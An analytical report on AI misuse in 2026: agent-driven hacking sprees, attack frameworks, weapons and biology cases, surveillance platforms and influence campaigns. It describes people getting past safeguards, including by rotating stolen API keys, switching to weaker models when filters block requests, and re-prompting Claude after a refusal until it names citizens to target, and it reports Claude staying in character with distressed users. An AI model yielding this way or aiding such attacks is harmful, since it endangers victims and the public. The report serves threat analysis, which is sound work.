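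The agents adapted their methods to each target. A conventional scanning program can also visit 1,200 sites, but it can't spend a day adapting to each one. At one large company, the agents found no weakness in the main public application, so they searched for other systems connected to it. They found a control panel with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they could run commands on the server. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said he had assumed that agents would need at least some supervision to do this.

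However, the reported breaches varied widely in severity. The appliance company SharkNinja said that the attacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. The farm equipment maker Deere found no sign of access to sensitive data, and the engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site that a supplier ran. Reuters could not determine how much data the hacker had taken, if any. According to TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents*, the hacker seems to have wanted lasting access to shopping and payment systems, which could allow theft later. TechRadar also stresses that the 5,000 dollars is an estimate, and that it is hard to tell which models did the work. Most of the companies listed in the hacker's records did not reply to Reuters, so the count of 100 depends heavily on those records.

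Despite these gaps, this case is stronger evidence of autonomy than GTG-1002, because an outsider watched the operation, journalists independently reviewed its activity, and several victims confirmed that something had happened. NDTV reports that the Israeli company Gambit Security documented another spree in September, in which attackers used AI agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records.

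### What most attackers use AI for

Famous cases are a poor guide to ordinary ones. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Most of these people wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 560 used the model to develop malware, and only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from the first computer an attacker controls to others on the same network. This stage made Singer and colleagues' test networks difficult, and it requires a model to respond to what it finds inside a live system. Eighty percent of the accounts had misused Claude Code, which can run commands by itself, so most of these people had an agent available but used it mainly to write code.

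Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the year to 56% in the second. They also saw more people with low or moderate skills using AI in live operations. The score adds together how threatening the person seems, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact, so an account can score highly without having harmed anyone. The researchers say that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, and that better detection may explain part of the rise.

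The accounts are also not a random sample, because Anthropic could only ban people it had caught, and Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to classify. The period ended before the public release of some of the attack frameworks that appear in later cases, so the 6.5% may be out of date.

The group GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many techniques as its 30. It differed from them in having software that let Claude carry out one stage after another. Singer and colleagues' experiment also suggested that the software around the model matters.

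### A framework anyone could download

Few attackers would have built such software themselves, but they no longer need to. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an open-source framework that gives AI agents the tools for penetration testing, a form of authorised hacking similar to red teaming. ARTEX has no built-in model, so users connect it to one of their choice.

On 13 November the FBI warned that various malicious actors had been using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, since at least August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some attackers went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in under three hours. The FBI judged that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and small groups run several campaigns at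 once. In South Korea, attackers used it against financial institutions and stole the personal information of about 67,000 people. The developer withdrew the original in October and denied involvement in the attacks, but copies still circulate.

Some of the larger numbers reported about ARTEX need careful interpretation. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) says that in one attack on customers of a backup service, the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* (2026) also describes attempted sign-ins. Infosecurity Magazine says the attack "enabled access" to that many accounts, but the number of successful sign-ins is unknown. Researchers also found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, but, as IBTimes UK points out, this doesn't show how many belonged to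 criminals. The developer said he had made ARTEX for security testers, and some of the panels may have belonged to them.

The three-hour figure is for the quickest attacks, not typical ones, and there is no comparable figure for the same people working without ARTEX. The FBI's warning is best read as evidence that many groups now find such frameworks worth using, which they presumably would not if the older tools worked as well.

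### What Google found between September and November

In September 2026, Google's security researchers reported a similar change over a shorter period. Attackers were moving from asking AI single questions to using systems that carry out several stages of an attack. In one six-hour campaign to steal passwords and keys, an agent scanned for weaknesses and fixed problems without constant human input. But The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that the researchers had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack on a live target that used a zero-day, a flaw for which no fix exists.

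In November, Google announced that it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) explains that the evidence came from a server an attacker had left exposed. The server held a framework called exploit_agent, connected to several models. When the makers of popular web software publish a security update, exploit_agent compares the old code with the new, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an attack on that flaw and launches it. People who have not installed the update are still vulnerable.

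The September statement that autonomous attacks were absent is compatible with the November report of one, because the two concern different tasks. The September statement was about flaws with no fix, whereas exploit_agent starts from the fix and can use it to work out where to look, which is much easier. This is still a real advance for attackers, because they no longer need a person to study each update, and updates appear constantly. How far defenders can respond by installing updates faster is a separate question.

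Google summed up its findings by saying "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived", but its detailed claims were narrower. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google did not say how many organisations the attackers had hit, name any victims or identify the operator. The server held stolen data, but Google did not establish that an attack written by exploit_agent had been used to steal it. A note in one of the files called the system a "pilot", so it may have been at an early stage.

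Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that Google distinguished what it had seen from attacks that are autonomous at every stage. According to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado* (2026), Google expected attacks with almost no human involvement within one to three months, which implies that it did not think they had already arrived. Fagerland goes further in his account of the lone operator, describing agents that carry out complex intrusions from start to finish. They may disagree partly because they count different things as intrusions, since getting into a shop's website is a smaller job than moving through a company's network and taking its data.

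If AI agents help many attackers, national or global attack totals should eventually rise. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August 2026, against an average of 8 a month in 2025. August was unusual, though, as OKDIARIO gives the monthly average for 2026 as 11. These figures also don't show how many of the exploits involved AI, so they can't replace the missing comparison.

### Who gains the most

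Anthropic concludes from its 2026 cases that attackers no longer need to be sophisticated to carry out sophisticated attacks. Some statistical evidence supports this. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between people's technical skill and the rest of their risk score, which means that differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest. But the sample included only attackers whom Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, and the correlation may be stronger or weaker among other attackers.

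The individual cases support a more modest claim, because none of the people involved was clearly a beginner. GTG-1002 and GTG-20006 were state-linked groups with expertise of their own, and the students had training. The lone operator knew enough to install Cairn and suggest tactics, but lacked either the knowledge or the care to keep Fagerland out.

Another case from Anthropic comes closer. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist working alone used stolen AI accounts to attack 42 organisations connected with European politics, and got into at least 14 of them. The activist also built a search engine for finding individuals in tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data. Anthropic presents this as an example of AI turning low-level activists into serious attackers. But it doesn't say how skilled the activist was beforehand, and the case would look much the same if the activist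 had already been an experienced programmer.

There is good evidence that AI lets people with some skill do much more work, but weaker evidence that it lets people with no skill carry out attacks at all. The FBI's statement about minimal expertise is the strongest evidence that AI enables beginners, but press accounts of the warning don't describe an individual case that would allow a comparison. The distinction may matter less to ordinary companies than it seems, because people with moderate computing skills far outnumber expert hackers. If each moderately skilled person can do what a team used to do, the number of attacks can rise sharply even if no beginners take part.

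### False results, noise and familiar weaknesses

Made-up findings are still a problem, as they were in GTG-1002. Amazon, which runs decoy computers to attract attackers, recorded ARTEX agents at work in October and early November 2026. IBTimes UK reports that Amazon could not verify what the agents claimed to have achieved on other people's systems. Help Net Security describes a related problem for defenders. After official fixes for two flaws in the web programming language PHP came out on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on the flaws appeared online. These did not work, but security teams had to check each one.

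False results slow down an attacker less than they would a historian, because an attacker can easily test them, for example by trying a stolen password on the account. Several groups in Anthropic's 2026 report built this kind of test into their systems. GTG-10007's agents kept revising their code until it worked on a lab copy of the target, and another group's agents retested each finding before adding it to their report. Unreliable models still waste money and time, but an attacker who pays four dollars an attempt can tolerate many failures.

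Attacks by agents also tend to be easy to notice. Google found that the public frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces of code that make them easier to catch. The FBI made a similar observation about ARTEX, but added that its speed leaves defenders little time to act on the alerts. GTG-20006 is an exception, since it used AI specifically to stay hidden. Agents seem to be easy to notice because of how people have built and used the popular frameworks, and Google expects this to change as the tools improve.

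A more lasting limit may be that the methods are mostly old. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, devices without security updates and deceptive emails among the methods in its 2026 cases, and says that no operation depended on a kind of attack new to defenders. GTG-10007 did find new flaws in security products, and the French-speaking activist used an undocumented flaw to get into at least four websites. But these were examples of familiar kinds of weakness, so familiar precautions still help against many of them. Anthropic also found that a person had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises, so greater autonomy did not always mean greater damage.

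Familiar weaknesses are common, however, and many are in systems that nobody checks. The FBI found ARTEX particularly effective against neglected systems such as supplier portals, old services and the software behind mobile apps. The lone operator's agents got into the large company this way, through a control panel they found only after failing to break into the main application. Before agents, such systems were partly safe because finding them took a skilled person hours of dull work that might yield nothing.

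## How far AI helps when the harm is physical

The lone hacker who used Cairn could tolerate failing eleven times out of twelve, because each attempt cost about four dollars and didn't use up anything needed for the next. Someone who wants to hurt people with a rocket or a disease can't work like that, because the plan needs materials, equipment and people who can use them, and every failure uses some of these up.

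Failed attempts also take longer than in hacking, and they are easier for others to notice. Cells take days to grow whether a person or an AI gives the instructions, and a builder whose rocket veers off course has to make another one. Suppliers may notice unusual orders, and neighbours may hear explosions. Money and education don't remove these difficulties. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had both, and its biological weapons still failed in the 1990s.

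The equipment and materials for a biological weapon cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to *AI让生物武器更易研发*, an article in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报 that summarizes reporting by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Brendan Walker-Munro, an Australian security researcher, told the ABC that having the method is different from being able to carry it out. A model can supply much of the method, but how much it can help someone carry it out depends on the weapon and on who is using the model.

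### Skill that is hard to write down

Researchers call part of this practical ability "tacit knowledge". *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) defines it as skills and insights that come from experience, context or muscle memory, and so are difficult to document or teach.

Measuring out food dye is a harmless example. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked beginners to prepare 15 samples of yellow food dye at different strengths, using a micropipette, a hand-held tool that draws up tiny volumes of liquid. The written instructions are short, but a beginner has to learn how hard to press the plunger and how to notice an air bubble, mostly by making mistakes. Every sample had to be within 5% of the correct strength. So few participants managed this at first that the researchers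 added an easier target of 10% on the second day to let people move on to other work.

Jia and her co-authors work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent biological catastrophes, and they think people take too much comfort from tacit knowledge. The term covers skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a person learns manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only the basic skills, which are common. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and 7,500 students enter a yearly competition to engineer organisms.

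These figures show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work. But most of them learned it in a teaching laboratory with someone to correct them, so the figures are weaker evidence about a person who has only a laptop and a laboratory bench.

### Rockets and drones

The clearest evidence on conventional weapons comes from people who already had the equipment. Anthropic describes a group in northern Yemen that was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of other missiles. The group used Claude to write the guidance software, which steers a rocket and keeps it stable. It ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all.

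The group test-fired a guided rocket, and the test apparently failed. Within hours, its members went back to Claude to ask why. Anthropic has no evidence that they put a working weapon into service, although it could see only part of the programme. It banned the accounts and shared what it knew with governments and companies. By then the group had built its own simulation software, which runs offline without Claude, so it kept some of what it had gained despite the ban.

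Claude did work in this case that would otherwise have needed several software engineers, who are scarce and expensive. It did not supply the rocket, the fuel, the launch site or the people who knew how to handle them. Anthropic says that in all its weapons-software cases the users already had access to the hardware and experience with it. After a failed test like this one, a model can analyze the flight data and suggest a correction in an afternoon, but the group then has to build and launch another rocket to find out whether the correction works, which takes longer.

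In the second case, a small team in Russia, probably freelancers, set out in May 2026 to build a swarm of explosive drones. They used Claude to write software that would let the drones share information, recognise targets and steer into them. In their design, a small onboard language model could choose a target, including a person, and order the detonation without a human decision. They trained the recognition system on footage of fighting in Ukraine, tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic reports no flight by an actual swarm.

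Of the nine accounts that Anthropic linked to this team, eight did only ordinary freelance programming. The members claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and other state bodies. Anthropic could not confirm this and doesn't believe they were a state organisation. If that is right, a few freelance programmers got a long way with the programming part of a project that would once have seemed like the work of a defence contractor.

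Anthropic began reporting cases like these only in 2026, and better models are a likely reason. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Jacob Klein, who leads the company's misuse investigations. He said that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving drone or missile software.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives a rough idea of how capable AI models are now. In one test, a model had to write software that would fly a simulated drone into a vehicle, using only the drone's camera and simple sensors. It had twelve launches to improve its code, and after each one it received the data a human engineer would get from a test flight. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of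 launches and one moving at road speed on 47%. It hit a dull-coloured car on 8%. No model could consistently hit vehicles that were camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 hit its target on 20% of 540 launches. Kimi K3, the best-performing open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) in the comparison, hit its target on 1.6%.

The low scores in the harder settings are somewhat reassuring, since real targets usually aren't painted red and white and placed in an empty field. But a simulated crash doesn't destroy a drone, so a team could let the model try many more than twelve times. The simulation leaves out faulty parts, bad weather its designers didn't anticipate, and everything involved in building the drone. Anthropic acknowledges that nothing replaces tests on real hardware, and expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to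 remain an important constraint "for now".

### Five cases in biology

Anthropic also published five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. The users were working scientists outside the United States, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. If they didn't, these cases are not misuse as this report defines it. Anthropic is concerned about them because the same research can lead to a vaccine or to a more dangerous virus, and because the users hid who or where they were.

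In the first case, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, at a military research institute, would make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists unauthorised access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. The research continued, and Claude later helped edit the resulting papers.

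In the second case, a single researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about adapting a virus to mammals. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this work, so the researcher used two of its weakest models. They helped mainly with data analysis and study planning, and Anthropic judged the benefit small and largely clerical.

Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, did more in the third case. In about an hour it drafted a complete grant application for research on a family of viruses, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the analysis plans, and the filters did not block it. The last two cases concerned toxins that researchers were redesigning, largely for medical purposes, and the filters mostly did not intervene there either. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't determine from a technical request whether the person wants to make a painkiller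 or a poison, and that only vetted users should have access to the strongest biological capabilities.

In all five cases, the AI worked on documents, data and designs for people who already had training and, in at least some cases, a laboratory. Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and security at King's College London, sees this use of AI by trained people as the more immediate risk. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian article, she says that it amplifies existing expertise but doesn't remove the need for it. Writing a grant application in an hour instead of a month also brings a laboratory only slightly closer to a result, because the experiments may take years.

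Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is about to cause a biological attack. In a separate check covering 30 days, it found about 35 research efforts linked to hostile states, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

None of these cases shows what AI does for someone with no training. Hong and colleagues tested that directly in the summer of 2025, in the largest published trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus. Their only training was in safety and, before they were assigned to groups, some basics of using AI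 models. The AI models ran without their usual biological filters.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance, and with so few successes in either group, the trial was too small to settle much. Before it began, the researchers had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculated that, with tasks as hard as these turned out to be, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

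The researchers therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI made a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. At the low end of that range, AI makes success about a quarter less likely, and at the high end it more than doubles the chance. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

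Other measurements also suggest a modest benefit. People with AI got further through the procedures, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. They did best at keeping human cells alive and growing. In that task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without AI, and they finished about six days sooner. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what healthy cells look like, or how to hold a pipette, more easily than text can.

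The cell-growing result also supports Jia and colleagues. Experts expected growing cells to be hard because it relies on practical skill, but more than half of the beginners taught themselves to do it without AI.

A lack of hands-on skill does not fully explain why participants failed elsewhere. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a study by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. One task began with a choice of materials and method that a person could make at a computer. Of the 60 people with AI who got this far, the original analysis counted 56 as having asked for the right materials, but only 29 used a combination in their last attempt that could have worked.

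Twelve people completed the task. That is 21% of 56, which makes the bench work look like a severe obstacle, but it is 41% of the 29 who started correctly. If all 60 had started correctly and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have finished. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose well may also have been better at bench work. Even so, the reanalysis suggests that better advice alone could have raised the success rate considerably, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes.

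The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models can help a beginner, and probably understates their help. But the trial also made the work easier than it would be in practice. Hong and colleagues provided a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and the participants never had to carry out the separate tasks as one continuous project. Someone acting alone would have to find the money, space and supplies without arousing suspicion.

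### Anthropic's two thresholds

AI companies can't wait for an eight-week trial each time they finish a model, so they judge how dangerous it is from faster tests and expert opinion. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two thresholds Anthropic uses for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the second, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts whose absence now limits the development of new weapons.

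Anthropic's judgements over 2026 were as follows:

| Date | Model | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Mythos 5 | Reached | Not reached, but "a much less clear judgment" than before |
| July | Opus 5 | Reached | Not reached |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | Reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |

In June, Anthropic added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That fits the five biological cases, in which people with laboratories and training could make the most use of a model.

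The CB-1 judgement seems to conflict with the trial, where beginners gained little. But the trial used models about a year older, and "meaningfully help" is a lower bar than success. Anthropic also says it "treats" Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, which leaves room for caution where the evidence is mixed. The company acted on this caution when it launched Fable 5, the version for the general public, with almost all biology questions blocked, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*.

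The CB-2 judgement depends heavily on how the threshold is worded, and Anthropic changed the wording in 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, notes that the earlier version concerned help to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The newer one concerns whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet, because a model might help a team of experts a great deal and still be unable to replace the best of them. The June statement about well-resourced attackers is close to what the old wording described.

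Outsiders have trouble checking these judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the judgements depend on tests that take a lot of human labour. Such tests are slow to repeat, and few people outside the company have both the expertise and access to a model without its safeguards.

### Laboratories that an AI can operate

Everything so far assumes that a person does the bench work. Some laboratories now use robots for much of it. In a cloud laboratory, customers send instructions for experiments over the internet, and machines carry them out. An AI agent that can send such instructions is connected to physical equipment.

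This reduces the need for some kinds of tacit knowledge more than others. A robot that handles liquids could prepare the 15 dye samples accurately without weeks of practice, and it would not skip a step. It can't necessarily diagnose a failed experiment. That used to require an experienced scientist, but AI models are getting better at it. In the reanalysed part of the trial, 31 of the 60 people failed because they chose poor materials or methods, and 17 more failed later, presumably most of them during the lab work. Better models would reduce the first kind of failure and automation would reduce the second, so a system with both might help a beginner far more than either would alone.

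This conclusion is inferred from separate pieces of evidence and has not been measured. Hong and colleagues warn that their figures don't apply to models combined with tools that automate laboratory work. The experts in 联合早报 expect the practical barrier to fall further as laboratories automate, but they don't estimate how far. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent obtaining biological materials for a weapon or running unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous biological agent.

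Some obstacles would also remain after automation. Cells would grow no faster, and people would still have to obtain materials, load the machines and repair them. A remote laboratory also belongs to a company that knows who its customers are and receives a precise description of each experiment before it starts. This gives the company a chance to spot misuse that nobody has when a person works at a private bench. David Heslop, a public health researcher in Australia, has proposed that a second AI system check high-risk experiments as they run. This would work only if the laboratory's owner wanted the check, so someone who bought the robots outright would be harder to stop, although that person would need more money and be easier to notice.

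Governments have begun to treat this equipment as sensitive. In October 2026, the US Treasury proposed rules to stop Americans from investing in certain foreign technologies, including "laboratory automation or cloud lab infrastructure", according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act*. But the rules are meant to keep rival states from gaining an advantage, and would not affect who can send an experiment to a US laboratory.

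### Checks on customers and orders

Physical materials give defenders a place to intervene that has no real equivalent in hacking. Many biological projects need synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make to order. These companies can check who the customer is and whether the sequence is dangerous, and the checks work the same way whether a person or an AI agent fills in the order form.

For years these checks were voluntary. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a story in the journal Science, reports that the United States issued a policy on 5 November 2026 requiring federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers and screen their orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said it would make misuse harder, but he and others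 pointed to gaps. For example, the agency that has to implement it has not received adequate funding.

The largest gap in the new American DNA screening policy is that it covers only federal grantees (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Someone planning an attack is unlikely to be using a federal grant. The policy could still help indirectly if suppliers find it simpler to screen every customer than to run two systems, as Esvelt hopes they will. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, would rather have Congress require screening for every customer. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules could also spread abroad, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the American market.

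Advocates of screening don't expect every supplier to screen fully soon. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers will screen both orders and customers, and 90% will recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They also want to keep attackers from learning which suppliers don't screen fully, because up to a fifth might still not do so if the goal is met.

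AI makes screening more difficult. The traditional method compares an order with a list of known dangerous sequences, but AI tools can design dangerous sequences that are on no list. From 13 October 2026, American standards were due to require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, whether or not they resemble a known threat. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) pointed out in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not yet published guidance on how to do this.

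For rockets and drones, the nearest equivalent is export control, and here an agent can help with getting the materials. In another of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude and browser agents to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The agents collected prices and supplier links for about 40 items per tender, and Claude drafted the tender documents and emails. In briefings, the manager described the work as a way round European trade controls. Anthropic found this kind of activity especially hard to detect, because a request for a quote looks the same whoever sends it. The AI saved the bureau much clerical work, but a supplier still had to agree to sell the goods and someone had to get them across a border.

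## Who would want to use such a system as a weapon

The argument's third premise, that some people want to cause serious harm, covers two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that some people would use a powerful AI system to harm others, which hackers, spies and weapons builders have already done. The second, that some people would use it to kill as many as possible, needs separate evidence. The procurement manager in Moscow and the lone hacker who used Cairn both used AI agents for harmful plans, but neither had anything to gain from killing people. The manager wanted to fill orders, and the hacker apparently wanted a way into online shops' payment systems.

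### Five aims

What attackers want determines which connections are useful to them. It also determines which outcomes would be a disaster for the attackers themselves.

| Aim | What the attacker would want from a connected AI | What holds the attacker back |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Many cheap attempts at theft, fraud and extortion | Victims must be able to pay, and police attention is bad for business |
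| Intelligence | Lasting access to other people's systems, and quick sorting of what they contain | Discovery ends the access, and another state may retaliate |
| Political effect | Publicity, propaganda and pressure on opponents | Supporters may turn away, and there must be someone left to persuade |
| Power over a state | Surveillance and enforcement with fewer officials | A ruler needs living subjects and a working economy |
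| Mass death | Expertise, planning and help with weapons | Mainly the difficulty of the task and the need for helpers |

Killing everybody would defeat the purpose of the attackers in the first four rows. Many attackers have more than one aim, and some sell their services to people with other aims. Weapons have no row of their own because people build them for different reasons. The group in northern Yemen presumably wanted its missiles for a war, so its aim was probably power or political effect, even though working missiles would kill people.

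### Thieves and paid propagandists

A fraudster needs victims who have money and keep trusting him. Anthropic found that a studio in China had built more than 20 dating apps and filled them mostly with characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio advertised the apps as fully human, and users bought in-app coins to keep chatting. For live video calls, which Claude couldn't make, the studio hired real people. When some users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude stayed in character. The studio harmed its victims, but its income depended on their being well enough to keep paying.

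Criminals who want money can gain access that is also useful for other purposes. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters claimed they could remotely control the current in the home car chargers of an energy company's customers. An extortionist can threaten to use such control, and someone who wanted to cause damage could use it directly.

Some companies also sell political influence campaigns. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency that changed political sides depending on who was paying. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people seem to have read them. Using a model to write articles doesn't by itself attract readers, and the operations that reached the most people worked through state media, which already had an audience.

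People can also use propaganda to get others to commit violence. A Russian-speaking operator who ran news content for a radio station in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

### An activist with stolen AI accounts

A French-speaking activist with political aims and no known state backing attacked 42 organisations in the spring of 2026. Anthropic, which labels this person GTG-50029, says the targets included European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the software companies that serve them.

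The activist began by stealing API keys to use AI without paying for it. An API key is a kind of password that lets a program use an AI model at the key owner's expense. The activist wrote a program that searched publicly available software for keys their owners had left exposed. The program then switched between these keys so that the activist's requests blended in with the owners' own. The campaign ran entirely on stolen keys for a month.

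The activist directed a set of AI agents that studied the targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different models. Claude helped develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, which gave the activist administrator access to at least four sites. Agents also copied about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform for running political campaigns. The activist tampered with another victim's backups so that restoring the site would have restored the activist's access. At a media outlet, a hidden script collected technical details from thousands of readers' browsers while the activist searched for the editors' logins.

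In total, the activist took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. The activist prepared a site for leaking the material and built a search engine called "fafsearch", which combined the new data with older leaks, such as national health identifiers and information from breaches in the justice system. Visitors to a hidden website could search by name for people linked to the targeted political movement.

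The activist published this data, apparently for the sake of exposure, whereas a thief would have sold it and a spy would have kept quiet about having it. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the activist wanted the people in the database dead. But a violent person could use the same search engine to find an address, so the harm doesn't depend only on what its builder wanted.

### People who want power over others

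The largest system in Anthropic's surveillance cases was built for a government. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, used Claude as the main programmer of Lakana 360, a platform for the country's intelligence service. It monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three national phone networks. It can recognise people by voice when they change SIM cards, and infer secret meetings. It also writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had the warrant requirement removed from this feature. The platform uses models on the government's own machines, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the subscriber.

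Governments have always been able to spy on their citizens, but thorough surveillance required a large staff of clerks, translators and analysts, any of whom might leak a file or refuse an order. AI can replace some of them. One operator, probably working for Chinese state security, used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts. The operator compiled files on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and other religious figures, each with a section on anything that might give the authorities leverage over the person. Claude sometimes refused such work. When a Chinese police academy student asked for a report on suppressing unrest, Claude declined at first, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control".

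The researchers David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that people concerned about humanity's future should pay more attention to malevolent individuals who gain power, meaning people with strong traits of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism. Dictators with such traits were behind some of the worst atrocities in history. Hitler, Stalin and Mao did not want the human race to end, but they caused the deaths of tens of millions of people. Althaus has also written that people who would do great damage if they had power plausibly far outnumber people who want everyone dead, though he knew of no numerical estimate of how many people want everyone dead.

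The comparison seems right, because power is a much more common ambition than extinction. However, most people with malevolent traits never gain much power, so the size of the group overstates the danger from it. Those who do reach the top of a state can buy AI systems openly, and the law may be on their side. But they lack people who will carry out any order, and a connected AI without effective safeguards could partly make up for that.

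The Malian consultant and the Chinese student may have just wanted to be paid or to do well at their work, so they needn't be malevolent in this sense. A cruel ruler can benefit from what such people build without using an AI model himself.

### Whom the reports miss

None of the people in these cases appears to have wanted to kill as many people as possible. This is only weak evidence that no such users exist, because Anthropic can describe only the people it caught and must infer their aims mostly from what they typed. It regards open statements of harmful intent as a sign that a person is not very sophisticated, since a more capable person would present the work as ordinary research.

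People working on a weapons programme may not know its purpose. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If they had used an AI model, an investigator reading their conversations with it would have found scientists asking honest questions.

A study can also easily miss rare kinds of people by chance. Suppose that one malicious user in 10,000 wanted mass death. A random sample of 832 malicious users, the number of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, would include no such person about 92% of the time. Researchers have had to rely mainly on history and thought experiments to learn about people this rare.

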